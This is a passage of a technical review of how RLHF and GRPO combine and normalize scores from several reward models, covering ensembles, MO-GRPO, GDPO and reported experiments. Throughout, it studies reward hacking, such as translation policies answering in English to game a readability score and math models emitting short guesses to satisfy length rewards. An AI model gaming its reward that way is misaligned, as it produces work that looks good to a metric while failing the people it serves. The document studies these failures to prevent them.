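Fu and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid on a single reward, training Gemma2-2B with PPO and a very weak KL penalty. When they trained on the raw reward, the model's length-controlled win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell to 0.1%. With the log-sigmoid and an 85th-percentile reference, the win rate was 47.6%, so the log-sigmoid prevented the collapse but didn't improve on the starting model by this measure. Without length control, the win rate was 53.8%. On the researchers' own test prompts, the log-sigmoid model's reward kept rising while its win rate fell.

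Two alternatives did better. Rescaling rewards by the lowest and highest scores seen so far in training reached 67.0%. Using the win probability itself, σ(r − r_ref), instead of its logarithm reached 70.8%. Both keep the reward within fixed or nearly fixed limits, whereas the log-sigmoid has no lower limit. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards destabilize the network that PPO uses to predict future reward. In their experiments with GRPO, which has no such network, the win probability had a smaller advantage over the raw reward. Their comparison is therefore mainly evidence about stable training and doesn't test the logical AND.

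Averaging win probabilities across goals, instead of adding their logarithms, gives the expected share of goals on which a response is good, so a near-certain success on one goal can partly make up for a likely failure on another. In the example above, the balanced response would get 0.90 and the lopsided one 0.72. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this average to train image generators, partly because its reward models' scores have different ranges. It compares each image with several others from the pretrained model instead of a single reference. The scale of the rewards still matters, but as it grows, each comparison becomes a clear win or loss and the average over comparisons approaches the quantile score from the previous section. The paper reports better results than DPO with one reward and with several, though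 its method also changes how training pairs are selected.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, tested the log-sigmoid sum on pairs of pass-or-fail rewards. In one experiment, a model solving mathematics problems received one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The transform turns each reward R, which is 0 or 1, into log σ(4(R − ½)). This is −2.13 for a failure and −0.13 for a success, a difference of exactly 2. The transformed sum is therefore a constant plus twice the ordinary sum, and GRPO computes the same advantages for both.

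The two sums therefore gave almost the same results. With Qwen3-1.7B, the log-sigmoid sum produced correct answers 12.5% of the time and the ordinary sum 11.9%, compared with 31.0% for training on correctness alone. Under both sums, nearly all responses met the length limit, and the model learned to give only a guess. The log-sigmoid can act as a logical AND only if the scores are graded, because transforming a two-valued reward just changes its weight and adds a constant.

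A strict AND, which rewards an answer only if it is both correct and short, also led to 12.5% accuracy, since a lucky guess satisfies both conditions. Li and colleagues had more success with a rule that rewards correct answers of any length and adds a bonus for short ones. It kept accuracy at 28.2% and made responses a third shorter than training on correctness alone did. Developers who use this rule must decide which reward comes first, or use a procedure that trains briefly on each reward and picks the one that changes the policy least.

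## Experiments with several models of the same goal

The members of a reward ensemble all estimate the same quantity, so there is a correct way to match their scales, and any differences in zero point and unit are by-products of training. Combining helpfulness and harmlessness, by contrast, requires a value judgement about how much of one is worth a given amount of the other.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the score that member k gives to response y as

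rₖ(x, y) = q(x, y) + bₖ(x) + eₖ(x, y),

where q is the response's quality, bₖ(x) is an offset that is the same for every response to the prompt, and eₖ is an error that varies between responses. The offset plays the role of the arbitrary constant Cₖ(x), so it can change which response has the highest minimum or median, but not which has the highest mean.

A wrong unit does less harm here than with separate goals. Suppose five members make independent errors of equal size, and one member's scores are twice as large as they should be. That member gets a third of the weight in the sum instead of a fifth. The sum still estimates q, and the variance of its error rises by only 11%. If a harmlessness model's scores doubled, the policy would learn a different trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness.

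Raw scores can differ widely even among models trained on the same data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten such models scored each response, and the variance of their scores ranged from 3 to 14 across responses. Differences in offset could account for some of this variance.

### The first tests of cautious rules

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ensembles prevent overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, labelling the training comparisons and scoring the final responses. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. Each ensemble had five small reward models with the same pretrained network and training data, but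 different random seeds for the output layer and data order.

"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compared three ways to combine the scores from several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance across models. In best-of-n selection with n up to 12,500, all three rules beat the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, using the mean eventually led to overoptimization, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not. In PPO training, these last two rules prevented overoptimization with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

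The minimum's success suggests that the members' offsets were small. If they had been large, the minimum would have been the score of whichever member had the lowest offset on each prompt, and it would have done about as well as a single model. Small offsets are plausible for members that all start from the same network.

The variance penalty has its own scale problem. If every member's scores double, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so a developer must halve λ to keep the same ranking. A λ that works for one ensemble may therefore be wrong for another. Subtracting the standard deviation instead avoids this problem, because it doubles with the mean. For the variance penalty, Hahami and colleagues derive λ = 1/(2β), which halves when the rewards double, because β must also double to keep the same policy. They also point out that a variance estimate from five members has a relative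 error of about 71%.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues ran a larger experiment, mostly with human comparisons, on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), answering helpfully in a dialogue, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

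On held-out data, the 25 models for a given task and size had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they often preferred different responses. When pairs of the largest models each chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, they agreed 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% if they did not. Choosing the best response depends only on the order of the scores, so differences in the scores' zero point or unit can't explain this disagreement.

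To make the median and minimum meaningful, Eisenstein and colleagues applied their penalty on the squared sum of scores in the two tasks with pairwise comparisons. With r⁺ for the score of the preferred response and r⁻ for the other, the loss for one pair is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + 0.01 · (r⁺ + r⁻)².

Adding a constant c to both scores leaves the first term unchanged but turns the sum in the second into r⁺ + r⁻ + 2c. The loss is lowest when zero lies halfway between the two scores. Models trained on the same pairs therefore get roughly the same zero for each training prompt, which is the average quality of the training responses to it. On a new prompt, each model has to predict that average, so their zeros can still differ.

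The penalty doesn't set the scale of the scores, since scores of 1 and −1 have the same sum as scores of 3 and −3. A member that scores on a larger scale will tend to give the lowest score to below-average responses and the highest to above-average ones. The minimum will therefore usually be that member's score when a response is below average, and another member's score when it is above average.

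*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) sets a similar zero point after training. Before taking the minimum over members, its theoretical method adjusts each member's score by subtracting that member's average score on responses to the same prompt that were not in its training data.

The table gives Eisenstein and colleagues' results for best-of-n selection with the largest reward models, using 64 samples for TL;DR and 32 for helpfulness. Each number is the percentage of prompts on which a still larger reward model scored the selected response above an ordinary response from the starting policy.

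| Rule | TL;DR, different pretraining seeds | TL;DR, same pretraining seed | Helpfulness, different pretraining seeds | Helpfulness, same pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0 | 87.3 | 81.6 | 80.5 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5 | 87.2 | 79.7 | 78.8 |
| Median | 88.9 | 86.7 | 79.8 | 79.0 |
| Minimum | 88.3 | 86.8 | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| Average single model | 85.3 | 85.3 | 77.9 | 77.9 |

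The mean did best in every column. It is also the only one of the four rules unaffected by remaining differences in offset, which could explain part of its lead. This can't be settled from the experiment, which has no comparison between ensembles trained with and without the penalty. Offsets are unlikely to explain the whole lead, though. With the smallest models and different pretraining seeds, the minimum (72.7%) and the mean minus the standard deviation (73.1%) both beat the mean (72.1%) on TL;DR.

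The order of the rules changed again in PPO training, where Eisenstein and colleagues report results for three of them. On TL;DR, with the largest reward models and the weakest KL penalty, policies trained on a single reward model received an average score of 1.73 from the larger model. With ensembles that used different pretraining seeds, the average score was 2.37 for the mean, 2.40 for the mean minus the standard deviation and 2.43 for the median. The gaps were wider on helpfulness with the smallest reward models and a weak penalty, where the scores were −0.35 for single models, 1.22 for the mean, 1.17 for the median and 0.64 for the mean minus the standard deviation.

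Comparing policies at the same KL penalty can mislead because combining scores changes their spread. When ensemble members partly disagree, their average varies less between responses than a typical member's score does, which acts like a stronger penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also plotted reward against the KL divergence each policy had reached. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds still gave the best trade-off between the two.

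Other researchers have found little difference between combining rules. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a three-member ensemble and got similar results from the mean and from the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. *BaseReward* (2025) reports that several more elaborate ways of combining reward models had no clear advantage over simple averaging.

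### Errors that all the members share

Ensembles did not stop every kind of reward hacking in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. In the human comparisons for helpfulness, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training on an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes them less likely to contain factual errors but also less informative.

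The ensemble members rewarded the same habits. If every member scores a longer summary higher, its mean, median and minimum scores are also higher, and normalizing each member's scores within the prompt doesn't change that. Subtracting the standard deviation helps only if the size of that advantage varies between members.

Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't reveal such shared errors. All the scores stay the same if we add a function h(x, y) to the quality q and subtract it from every member's error, for any h that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. For example, the members could give the same scores whether longer summaries were really better or the members all shared a bias towards length. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs outside evidence, such as human judgements or a check of the facts.

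Shared errors also limit how much an ensemble gains from more members. If J members have errors of variance σ² with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J).

When the members' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five members reduces the error variance to 60% of a single member's, and no number of members can reduce it below 50%. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a panel of four reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. But they measured the panel's errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel, so the true figure may be higher.

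Afrin and Shihab compared combining rules on school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems, and at least one solution was correct for 44 of them. Selecting by the mean score of five judges gave a correct solution for 12 problems. Selecting by the minimum score gave 13, as did a rule that penalizes disagreement, and using only the judge that had done best on separate problems gave 9. These differences are too small to favour any of the rules. Afrin and Shihab put each judge's scores on a common scale using one mean and one divisor for all prompts, which they note doesn't remove offsets that vary between prompts.

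### Reward models from successive rounds

Some developers repeat RLHF in rounds. In each round, they collect new comparisons of the latest policy's responses, train a new reward model and then train the policy again. This produces a series of reward models for the same goal, each possibly trained on different responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), again with a gold reward model in place of people.

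To measure how far each reward model was from the gold model, the researchers compared the distributions of the two models' scores. They first standardized each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and proved that this removes differences in zero point and unit. If R₂ = a · R₁ + b, with a > 0, the two models' standardized scores are identical because a and b cancel, as they do in z-scores within a prompt.

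The proof requires b to be the same for every prompt, so it doesn't cover the prompt-dependent constants that comparisons don't determine. As with other dataset-wide standardization, those constants can inflate a model's standard deviation, so the measure may show a difference that doesn't affect the optimal policy.

The measure can also miss real differences because it compares overall score distributions, not the scores of individual responses. If R₁'s scores are symmetric around zero, a model that reverses all their signs has the same distribution, even though it ranks the responses in the opposite order. Wolf and colleagues also tracked the policies' average gold scores, which would expose such a failure.

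They describe standardization only as part of this measurement. They combined reward models from different rounds by taking the plain mean or minimum of the scores, or by averaging the networks' parameters. These models' zeros could differ systematically. Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty, for instance, would place each model's zero near the average quality of its own training responses. If the policy improved from round to round, that average would rise, later models would score the same response lower, and the minimum would tend to follow the latest model.

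Overoptimization decreased over the four rounds but did not disappear, and most methods improved little after the third. In the first round, gold scores became negative once the policy's KL divergence exceeded about 200. In the fourth round, they stayed positive at that divergence when each round restarted from the original policy. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization.

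The most effective approach was to pool the comparisons from all rounds and train one new reward model on them. This also avoids having to match scales, since only one model produces the scores. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the models from all rounds was no better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, the mean and the minimum both improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to the results from pooled comparisons.

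### Few direct tests of normalization

These experiments vary the reward models, their training data or the combining rule. Few studies change only the normalization, even among those from 2025 and 2026.

In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) used nine public reward models to train two image generators to fill in missing parts of pictures. In one version, an image's score under each reward model is its average probability of beating the other candidates for the same prompt, as in the method of Lee and colleagues. In the other, it is the share of those candidates that the image outscores, which is a Borda count divided by the number of other candidates. Both versions average these scores across reward models and use the same training objective.

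GPT-4 rated the results out of 100. Win probabilities scored 83.66 with one image generator and 88.50 with the other, while ranks scored 83.72 and 88.54. The gaps, about 0.05 points, are far smaller than the standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.3 that Yuan and colleagues report for GPT-4's ratings of similar models. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using ranks, because they gave two reward models extra weight in the rank version to offset biases that ranking amplified. The nine models don't all have quite the same goal, since some judge visual appeal and others judge how well an image matches its description.

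*CSPF* (2026) includes an average of normalized scores and a log-sigmoid sum among its baselines for one pool of reward models. The log-sigmoid sum uses each model's median score over all training responses as the reference, so it lacks the separate reference for each prompt that Wang and colleagues' method needs.

The choice of normalization can make a large difference when the goals differ. *Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement* (2026) searches for molecules that bind to a protein, are easy to make and resemble known drugs. Adding z-scores of these three properties gave a hit ratio of 58.5, while adding scores rescaled to between 0 and 1 gave 23.2. An effect this large is less likely in an ensemble, where changing the members' weights doesn't change the goal.

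The experiments support averaging the scores of reward models that share a goal and have similar training. The mean usually does about as well as the cautious rules or better, and it doesn't require a common zero. But the experiments can't show whether z-scores or ranks would improve on the raw mean, or whether the minimum did worse in Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n tests because it is cautious or because the models' scales didn't match.

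Researchers could find out with little computation by using best-of-n selection, because they can reuse the same stored scores with every normalization and every rule. They could train members without the penalty and apply the minimum twice, once to the raw scores and once after subtracting each member's average for the prompt. The subtraction can't change which response has the highest mean, so any improvement in the minimum rule's results would measure the harm done by offsets. Dividing by each member's standard deviation as well would test the effect of differing units. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained networks, so others could run this test without repeating the pretraining.

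## Experiments that normalize rewards for different goals separately

When the rewards measure different goals, the wrong unit changes what the policy learns to do. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to translate English into Japanese. The total reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score. The readability score penalizes difficult Japanese words, and the policy learned to avoid them by answering in simple English. One of these English answers scored 0.99 for readability.

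### The total follows the reward that varies most

GRPO's advantage is the z-score of the total reward within a group of responses. Ichihara and colleagues calculate how closely it follows each of the rewards in the total. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of reward i within the group and σ that of the total. In large groups,

correlation of rᵢ with the advantage = (σᵢ² + covariances of rᵢ with the other rewards) / (σ · σᵢ).

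The numerator is the covariance of rᵢ with the total, and dividing by both standard deviations turns it into a correlation. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to σᵢ/σ. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the advantage depends almost entirely on the second reward.

MO-GRPO (Multi-Objective GRPO) instead computes a z-score for each reward within the group and adds the z-scores. With K rewards, the formula becomes

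correlation of rᵢ with the advantage = (1 + correlations of rᵢ with the other rewards) / √(K + Y),

where Y is the sum of the correlations over all ordered pairs of different rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two rewards.

Ichihara and colleagues also prove that rescaling a reward has no effect on these advantages, because its zero and unit cancel in each z-score.

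In the running example, doubling reward 2 changes which reward dominates the raw sum but has no effect on the sum of z-scores.

| Advantage computed from | Correlation with reward 1 | Correlation with reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Raw sum after doubling reward 2 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Sum of z-scores, before or after doubling | 0.65 | 0.65 |

With two rewards, separate normalization always makes their correlations with the total equal. With three or more, rewards that correlate with each other still have more influence. In the earlier example of five near-copies of a style reward and one accuracy reward, if accuracy and style are uncorrelated, the formula gives a correlation of 0.98 for each copy and 0.20 for accuracy. The imbalance is the same as in the example of two rewards with standard deviations of 5 and 1.

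Some developers use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean from the total reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Omitting the division doesn't help with the imbalance, because dividing a whole group by one number doesn't change any correlation within the group.

### A bandit problem and a translation task

Ichihara and colleagues first compared MO-GRPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO on a bandit problem, in which the policy repeatedly chooses one of 50 actions. Each action has a fixed value drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each of the three rewards is that value plus random noise, whose standard deviation is 10 for the first reward, 1 for the second and 0.1 for the third. The second reward also has a tenth of the first subtracted from it. Over five runs with groups of eight, MO-GRPO found better actions faster than the other two methods, which improved slowly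 or not at all on the two less variable rewards.

All three rewards favour the same actions, so this problem resembles an ensemble with one very noisy member more than a conflict between goals. When the policy picks actions at random, differences between the actions account for about 9% of the variance of the raw total and about 84% of the variance of the summed z-scores. Dividing by the standard deviation helps here because nearly all of the first reward's variation is noise. If the variation came from real differences in stakes, the same division would discard useful information.

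The translation experiments used rewards that do conflict. BLEURT, a neural network that scores translations, measured accuracy, and a formula called jReadability measured how easy the Japanese was to read. The readability scores varied two to three times as much as the BLEURT scores. Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters and asked GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, to compare each model's translations from before and after training.

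| Method | Llama: BLEURT | Llama: readability | Llama: wins | Sarashina: wins | Qwen: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | – | – | – |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% | 66.0% | 53.0% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% | 76.8% | 88.8% |

MO-GRPO won most often with all three models, but the rewards don't fully explain the win rates. Qwen's BLEURT score stayed at 0.67 under MO-GRPO and its readability rose only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the judge preferred the trained model 88.8% of the time.

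Translation into Chinese went wrong in the same way. Before training, 14.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese. GRPO raised this to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. Ichihara and colleagues then fixed the readability reward by adding a large penalty for text in any other language. After this change, only 1.2% of GRPO's outputs were not in Chinese, and its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Most of the damage therefore came from a flaw in the readability reward, and because that reward had a large scale, exploiting the flaw raised the combined reward a lot.

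They also compared MO-GRPO, which normalizes within each group, with a fixed normalization. For the fixed version, they measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on translation data from 2021, and used those numbers throughout training. This also prevented the reward hacking, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They conclude that the key is a reasonable scale for the rewards rather than normalization within each group. Fixed numbers require an extra pass over the data before training, and they may suit some kinds of text badly, since the mean and spread of the scores differ between news, literature and speech. But they keep the exchange rate between accuracy and readability the same for every prompt, as in the broad normalization that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend for moral theories.

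Giving opposed rewards equal influence can also leave both nearly unchanged. In a test on general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a preference model that favours long answers with a reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's average preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, ending at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider this the right outcome when two conflicting rewards both matter. A developer who wanted better answers and would accept some extra length would have gained nothing from the training.

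### Do more distinct advantages mean better ones?

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, January 2026) uses the same sum of z-scores, then subtracts the mean of these sums over the whole batch of prompts and divides by their standard deviation. This second normalization keeps the advantages from growing as the number of rewards increases, and without it some training runs failed to converge. It doesn't change the rewards' relative weights, because it treats every response in the batch alike.

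Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO discards information. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If one response fails both rewards and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 (with n − 1 as the divisor in the variance). If the second response passes both rewards instead, the totals are 0 and 2, but GRPO's advantages stay the same. GDPO doubles them to −1.41 and 1.41 in this case. Liu and colleagues also count how many different sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO can produce more, and the gap grows with the number of responses and rewards.

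The example shows that dividing by the standard deviation of the total hides the fact that passing two tests is a larger improvement than passing one. But the count of distinct advantages includes every distinction between responses, even those the developer doesn't care about. Ordinary GRPO would also produce more distinct advantages if the developer gave the two rewards weights of 1 and 1.1, because passing only the first test would then differ from passing only the second, but that wouldn't make 1.1 the right weight.

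*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple, 2026) extends the argument to rewards that vary continuously. It proves that if the other responses in the group stay the same, GRPO gives a response the same advantage for any combination of rewards with the same total. Separate normalization doesn't have this property. However, a developer who adds rewards on a deliberately chosen scale wants equal totals to be treated equally. A sum of z-scores breaks ties between equal totals using an exchange rate between rewards that depends on the other responses.

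Liu and colleagues give a further example, with three responses, in which they wrongly state that GDPO's advantages would not be zero. One reward gives the responses 1, 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 0 and 1. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO's advantages are also all zero, because each reward's z-scores are non-zero but those of the second are exactly the negatives of those of the first, so they cancel when added.

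The methods do differ in an example with four responses and three rewards. Suppose the rewards are (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), so that each response passes exactly one test and has a total of 1. GRPO does not change the policy. With separate normalization, the sums of z-scores are −0.15, −0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 (or ±0.13 with Liu and colleagues' divisor), so the third and fourth responses become more likely only because each passed a test that no other response passed. If the developer values the three tests equally, the rewards themselves do not justify this update.

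### What separate normalization maximizes

For pass-or-fail rewards, a short calculation shows where such updates lead. Let pₖ be the probability that the policy's response to a given prompt passes test k. In large groups, and leaving aside the KL penalty and other safeguards, Dr. GRPO moves the policy in the direction that raises p₁ + … + p_K fastest. Separate normalization divides the push from each test by its standard deviation, √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)). Since 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the derivative of 2 · arcsin(√p), the policy now moves in the direction that most quickly raises

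2 · arcsin(√p₁) + … + 2 · arcsin(√p_K).

If every response passes exactly one of three tests, the probabilities of passing them sum to 1 under any policy. The new objective is 3.14 for a policy that always passes the same test and 3.69, the maximum, for one that passes each test a third of the time. Separate normalization thus favours spreading successes across the goals, which adding the rewards does not. A developer might want that effect.

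The curve is steepest when p is close to 0 or 1, so a test's effective weight grows as passes or failures become rare, as with any variance normalization. Suppose that early in training, half of the 16 responses in a group have the right format and half have the right answer. Passing either test instead of failing it then adds 2 to a response's advantage, before any batch normalization. Later, 15 of the 16 have the right format and still only half are correct. Passing the format test now adds 4.1, while passing the correctness test still adds 2. A formatting error now lowers a response's advantage about twice as much as a wrong answer does, although the assigned weights have not changed. If all 16 responses have the right format, the format reward has no effect on that group.

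Graded rewards have a similar problem. If seven responses score 0.500 and an eighth scores 0.501, the eighth gets a z-score of 2.65, just as it would if the scores were 0 and 1. MO-GRPO's code adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this lowers the z-score only to about 2.

In a group of two, the method becomes a vote among the rewards, as every narrow normalization does. The size of the gaps then doesn't matter, and the choices can form a cycle. In the running example, A beats D by 0.6 on reward 1 and trails by only 0.08 on reward 2, but if a group contains only A and D, the two votes cancel and both get an advantage of zero.

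Ignoring the size of the gaps did little harm in the Japanese translation task. With groups of two, MO-GRPO scored 0.68 on BLEURT and 0.75 on readability for the Sarashina model, compared with 0.69 and 0.76 with groups of six. With two responses and two rewards, a pair in which one response is more accurate and the other more readable provides no training signal. The policy therefore can't learn from such a pair to sacrifice accuracy for readability, which may be why the method resisted reward hacking even with small groups.

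### Tool use, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on three tasks. In the first, small Qwen2.5 models learned to call external tools. One reward was 1 for the required format and 0 otherwise, and the other scored the correctness of the calls from −3 to 3. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO was 30.2% accurate and used the correct format 76.3% of the time. With GDPO, the figures were 32.8% and 80.7%. A 3-billion-parameter model improved less, from 39.2% to 40.9% in accuracy and from 81.6% to 82.2% in correct format.

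GRPO without standard deviation normalization did much worse on format. The smaller model reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format. The correctness reward has a range six times as wide as the format reward's, so it could easily dominate the raw total. Liu and colleagues did not try scaling both rewards to the same fixed range before adding them, which would have shown how much of GDPO's gain comes from correcting this mismatch.

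In the mathematics experiments, both rewards were already 0 or 1. One recorded whether the answer was correct and the other whether the response was at most 4,000 tokens long. The table gives results on one of the five benchmarks, AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
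| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO had fewer responses over the limit than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one. The arithmetic for pass-or-fail rewards predicts the effect on length. The smallest model learned to meet the limit almost every time within about 100 of the 500 training steps, and after that GDPO gave extra weight to the rare response that was too long. That extra weight doesn't explain the gains in accuracy. With the smallest model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps while GDPO's kept rising, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from more stable training.

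For programming, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with a reward for the share of test cases that its code passed, plus a length reward that it could earn only if the code passed every test. GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's across all four benchmarks, with about the same share of overlong responses. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs on every benchmark. On Codeforces problems, for example, 13.6% of GDPO's responses were too long and 1.8% had bugs, compared with 16.9% and 2.5% for GRPO.

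### Why lowering a weight may do little

Both methods let a developer weight each reward, but GRPO applies the weights to the raw rewards and GDPO applies them to the z-scores. Liu and colleagues found that these weights often fail to set priorities when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. On AIME, the share of overlong responses changed by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. The share clearly increased only when they lowered the weight to 0.25.

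GRPO's formula explains part of this. On a hard problem, all 16 responses may be wrong, so only the length reward varies. The total reward is then w · (length reward) plus a constant, where w is the weight on length. Dividing by the standard deviation removes w, so any positive weight gives the same advantages. GDPO keeps the weight, but the length reward is still the only one that varies in the group, so a smaller weight slows the move towards short wrong answers without reversing it.

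Liu and colleagues had more success when they changed the reward so that a response earned credit for being short only if it was also correct. This gives the same total reward as the rule that worked best in Li and colleagues' tests of pass-or-fail rewards. A group in which every answer is wrong no longer affects the policy. With GDPO and the new reward, DeepSeek-R1-7B reached 57.7% accuracy on AIME, compared with 53.1% with the old reward and 55.4% before training. The share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% with the old reward to 12.3% with the new one, still far below the 85.6% before training. With GRPO, the new reward gave 53.3% accuracy and 29.2% overlong responses. As expected, lowering the weight on the new length reward steadily increased the share of overlong responses.

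Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, encountered the same problem with speed. They trained a diffusion language model, which can fill in several tokens at once, with one reward for correct answers and another for tokens produced per step. When every response in a group is wrong, only speed distinguishes them, so the policy learns to produce wrong answers quickly. Separate normalization can't prevent this because it still gives the speed reward its full spread in such a group. Hu and colleagues therefore discard prompts for which no response is correct or speed hardly varies.

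Ablations on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, suggest that separate normalization and filtering both improve accuracy. The full method reached 90.3% accuracy at 5.58 tokens per step. Without separate normalization it reached 85.3% at 4.96 tokens, and without the filtering 87.2% at 5.27. Accuracy fell most, to 80.7%, when a third component was removed, which directly trains the model to reproduce its own correct answers.

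### Tests on captions and images

Separate normalization made its largest difference in Ye and colleagues' experiments with image captions. They used three rewards, each ranging from 0 to 1. The first is the share of a caption's claims that are correct and refer to something visible. The second is the share of a reference caption's content that the caption covers. The third measures the quality of the caption's language, and drops to 0 if the caption is less than half or more than twice as long as the reference.

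| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Correctness and coverage (DCScore) | Usefulness (CaptionQA) | Preference (CapArena) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| GRPO on the sum | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |
| Separate normalization | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |

Training on the raw sum left the model worse than before on all three benchmarks. Noise is unlikely to explain so large a gap, although the preference score is imprecise. Ye and colleagues report both −12.0 and −19.0 for what appears to be the same configuration. A raw sum can therefore fail even when the rewards share a range from 0 to 1, because rewards with the same range can vary by very different amounts within a group. But Ye and colleagues compared separate normalization only with an equally weighted raw sum, so fixed weights suited to each reward's typical variation might also have prevented the failure.

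In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) obtained a much less favourable result with image generation. One reward was PickScore, a preference model that mostly reflects how attractive an image is. The other measured faithfulness to the prompt as the share of "yes" answers to a checklist of questions, such as whether a requested object is present. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on these two rewards, each with a weight of 1, using either GDPO or a raw sum. A language model then compared the resulting images for 1,000 prompts.

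GDPO's images won 51.3% of the comparisons and the raw sum's won 48.7%. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so this is close to a tie. On faithfulness alone, the raw sum won 57.2% to 42.8%. The exact margin is uncertain because Ban and colleagues extracted the faithfulness verdicts from the judge's written reasoning with a keyword search that failed for 30–40% of the judgements. Still, GDPO appears to have done worse on faithfulness, the goal for which Ban and colleagues had built the checklist. This is probably because equalizing the two rewards' spreads gave faithfulness less weight than it had in the raw sum.

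Ban and colleagues also tried treating every checklist question as a separate reward, with its own z-score. Their training prompts have 18.5 faithfulness questions on average, so this version gave faithfulness far more weight, and that weight grew with the length of the checklist. It lost to GDPO by 47.2% to 52.8% overall and to the raw sum by 46.1% to 53.9%. A developer who normalizes rewards separately therefore has to decide what counts as one reward, because averaging 18 scores for a goal before normalizing produces a different policy from normalizing each of the same scores individually.

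### A comparison with fixed scales

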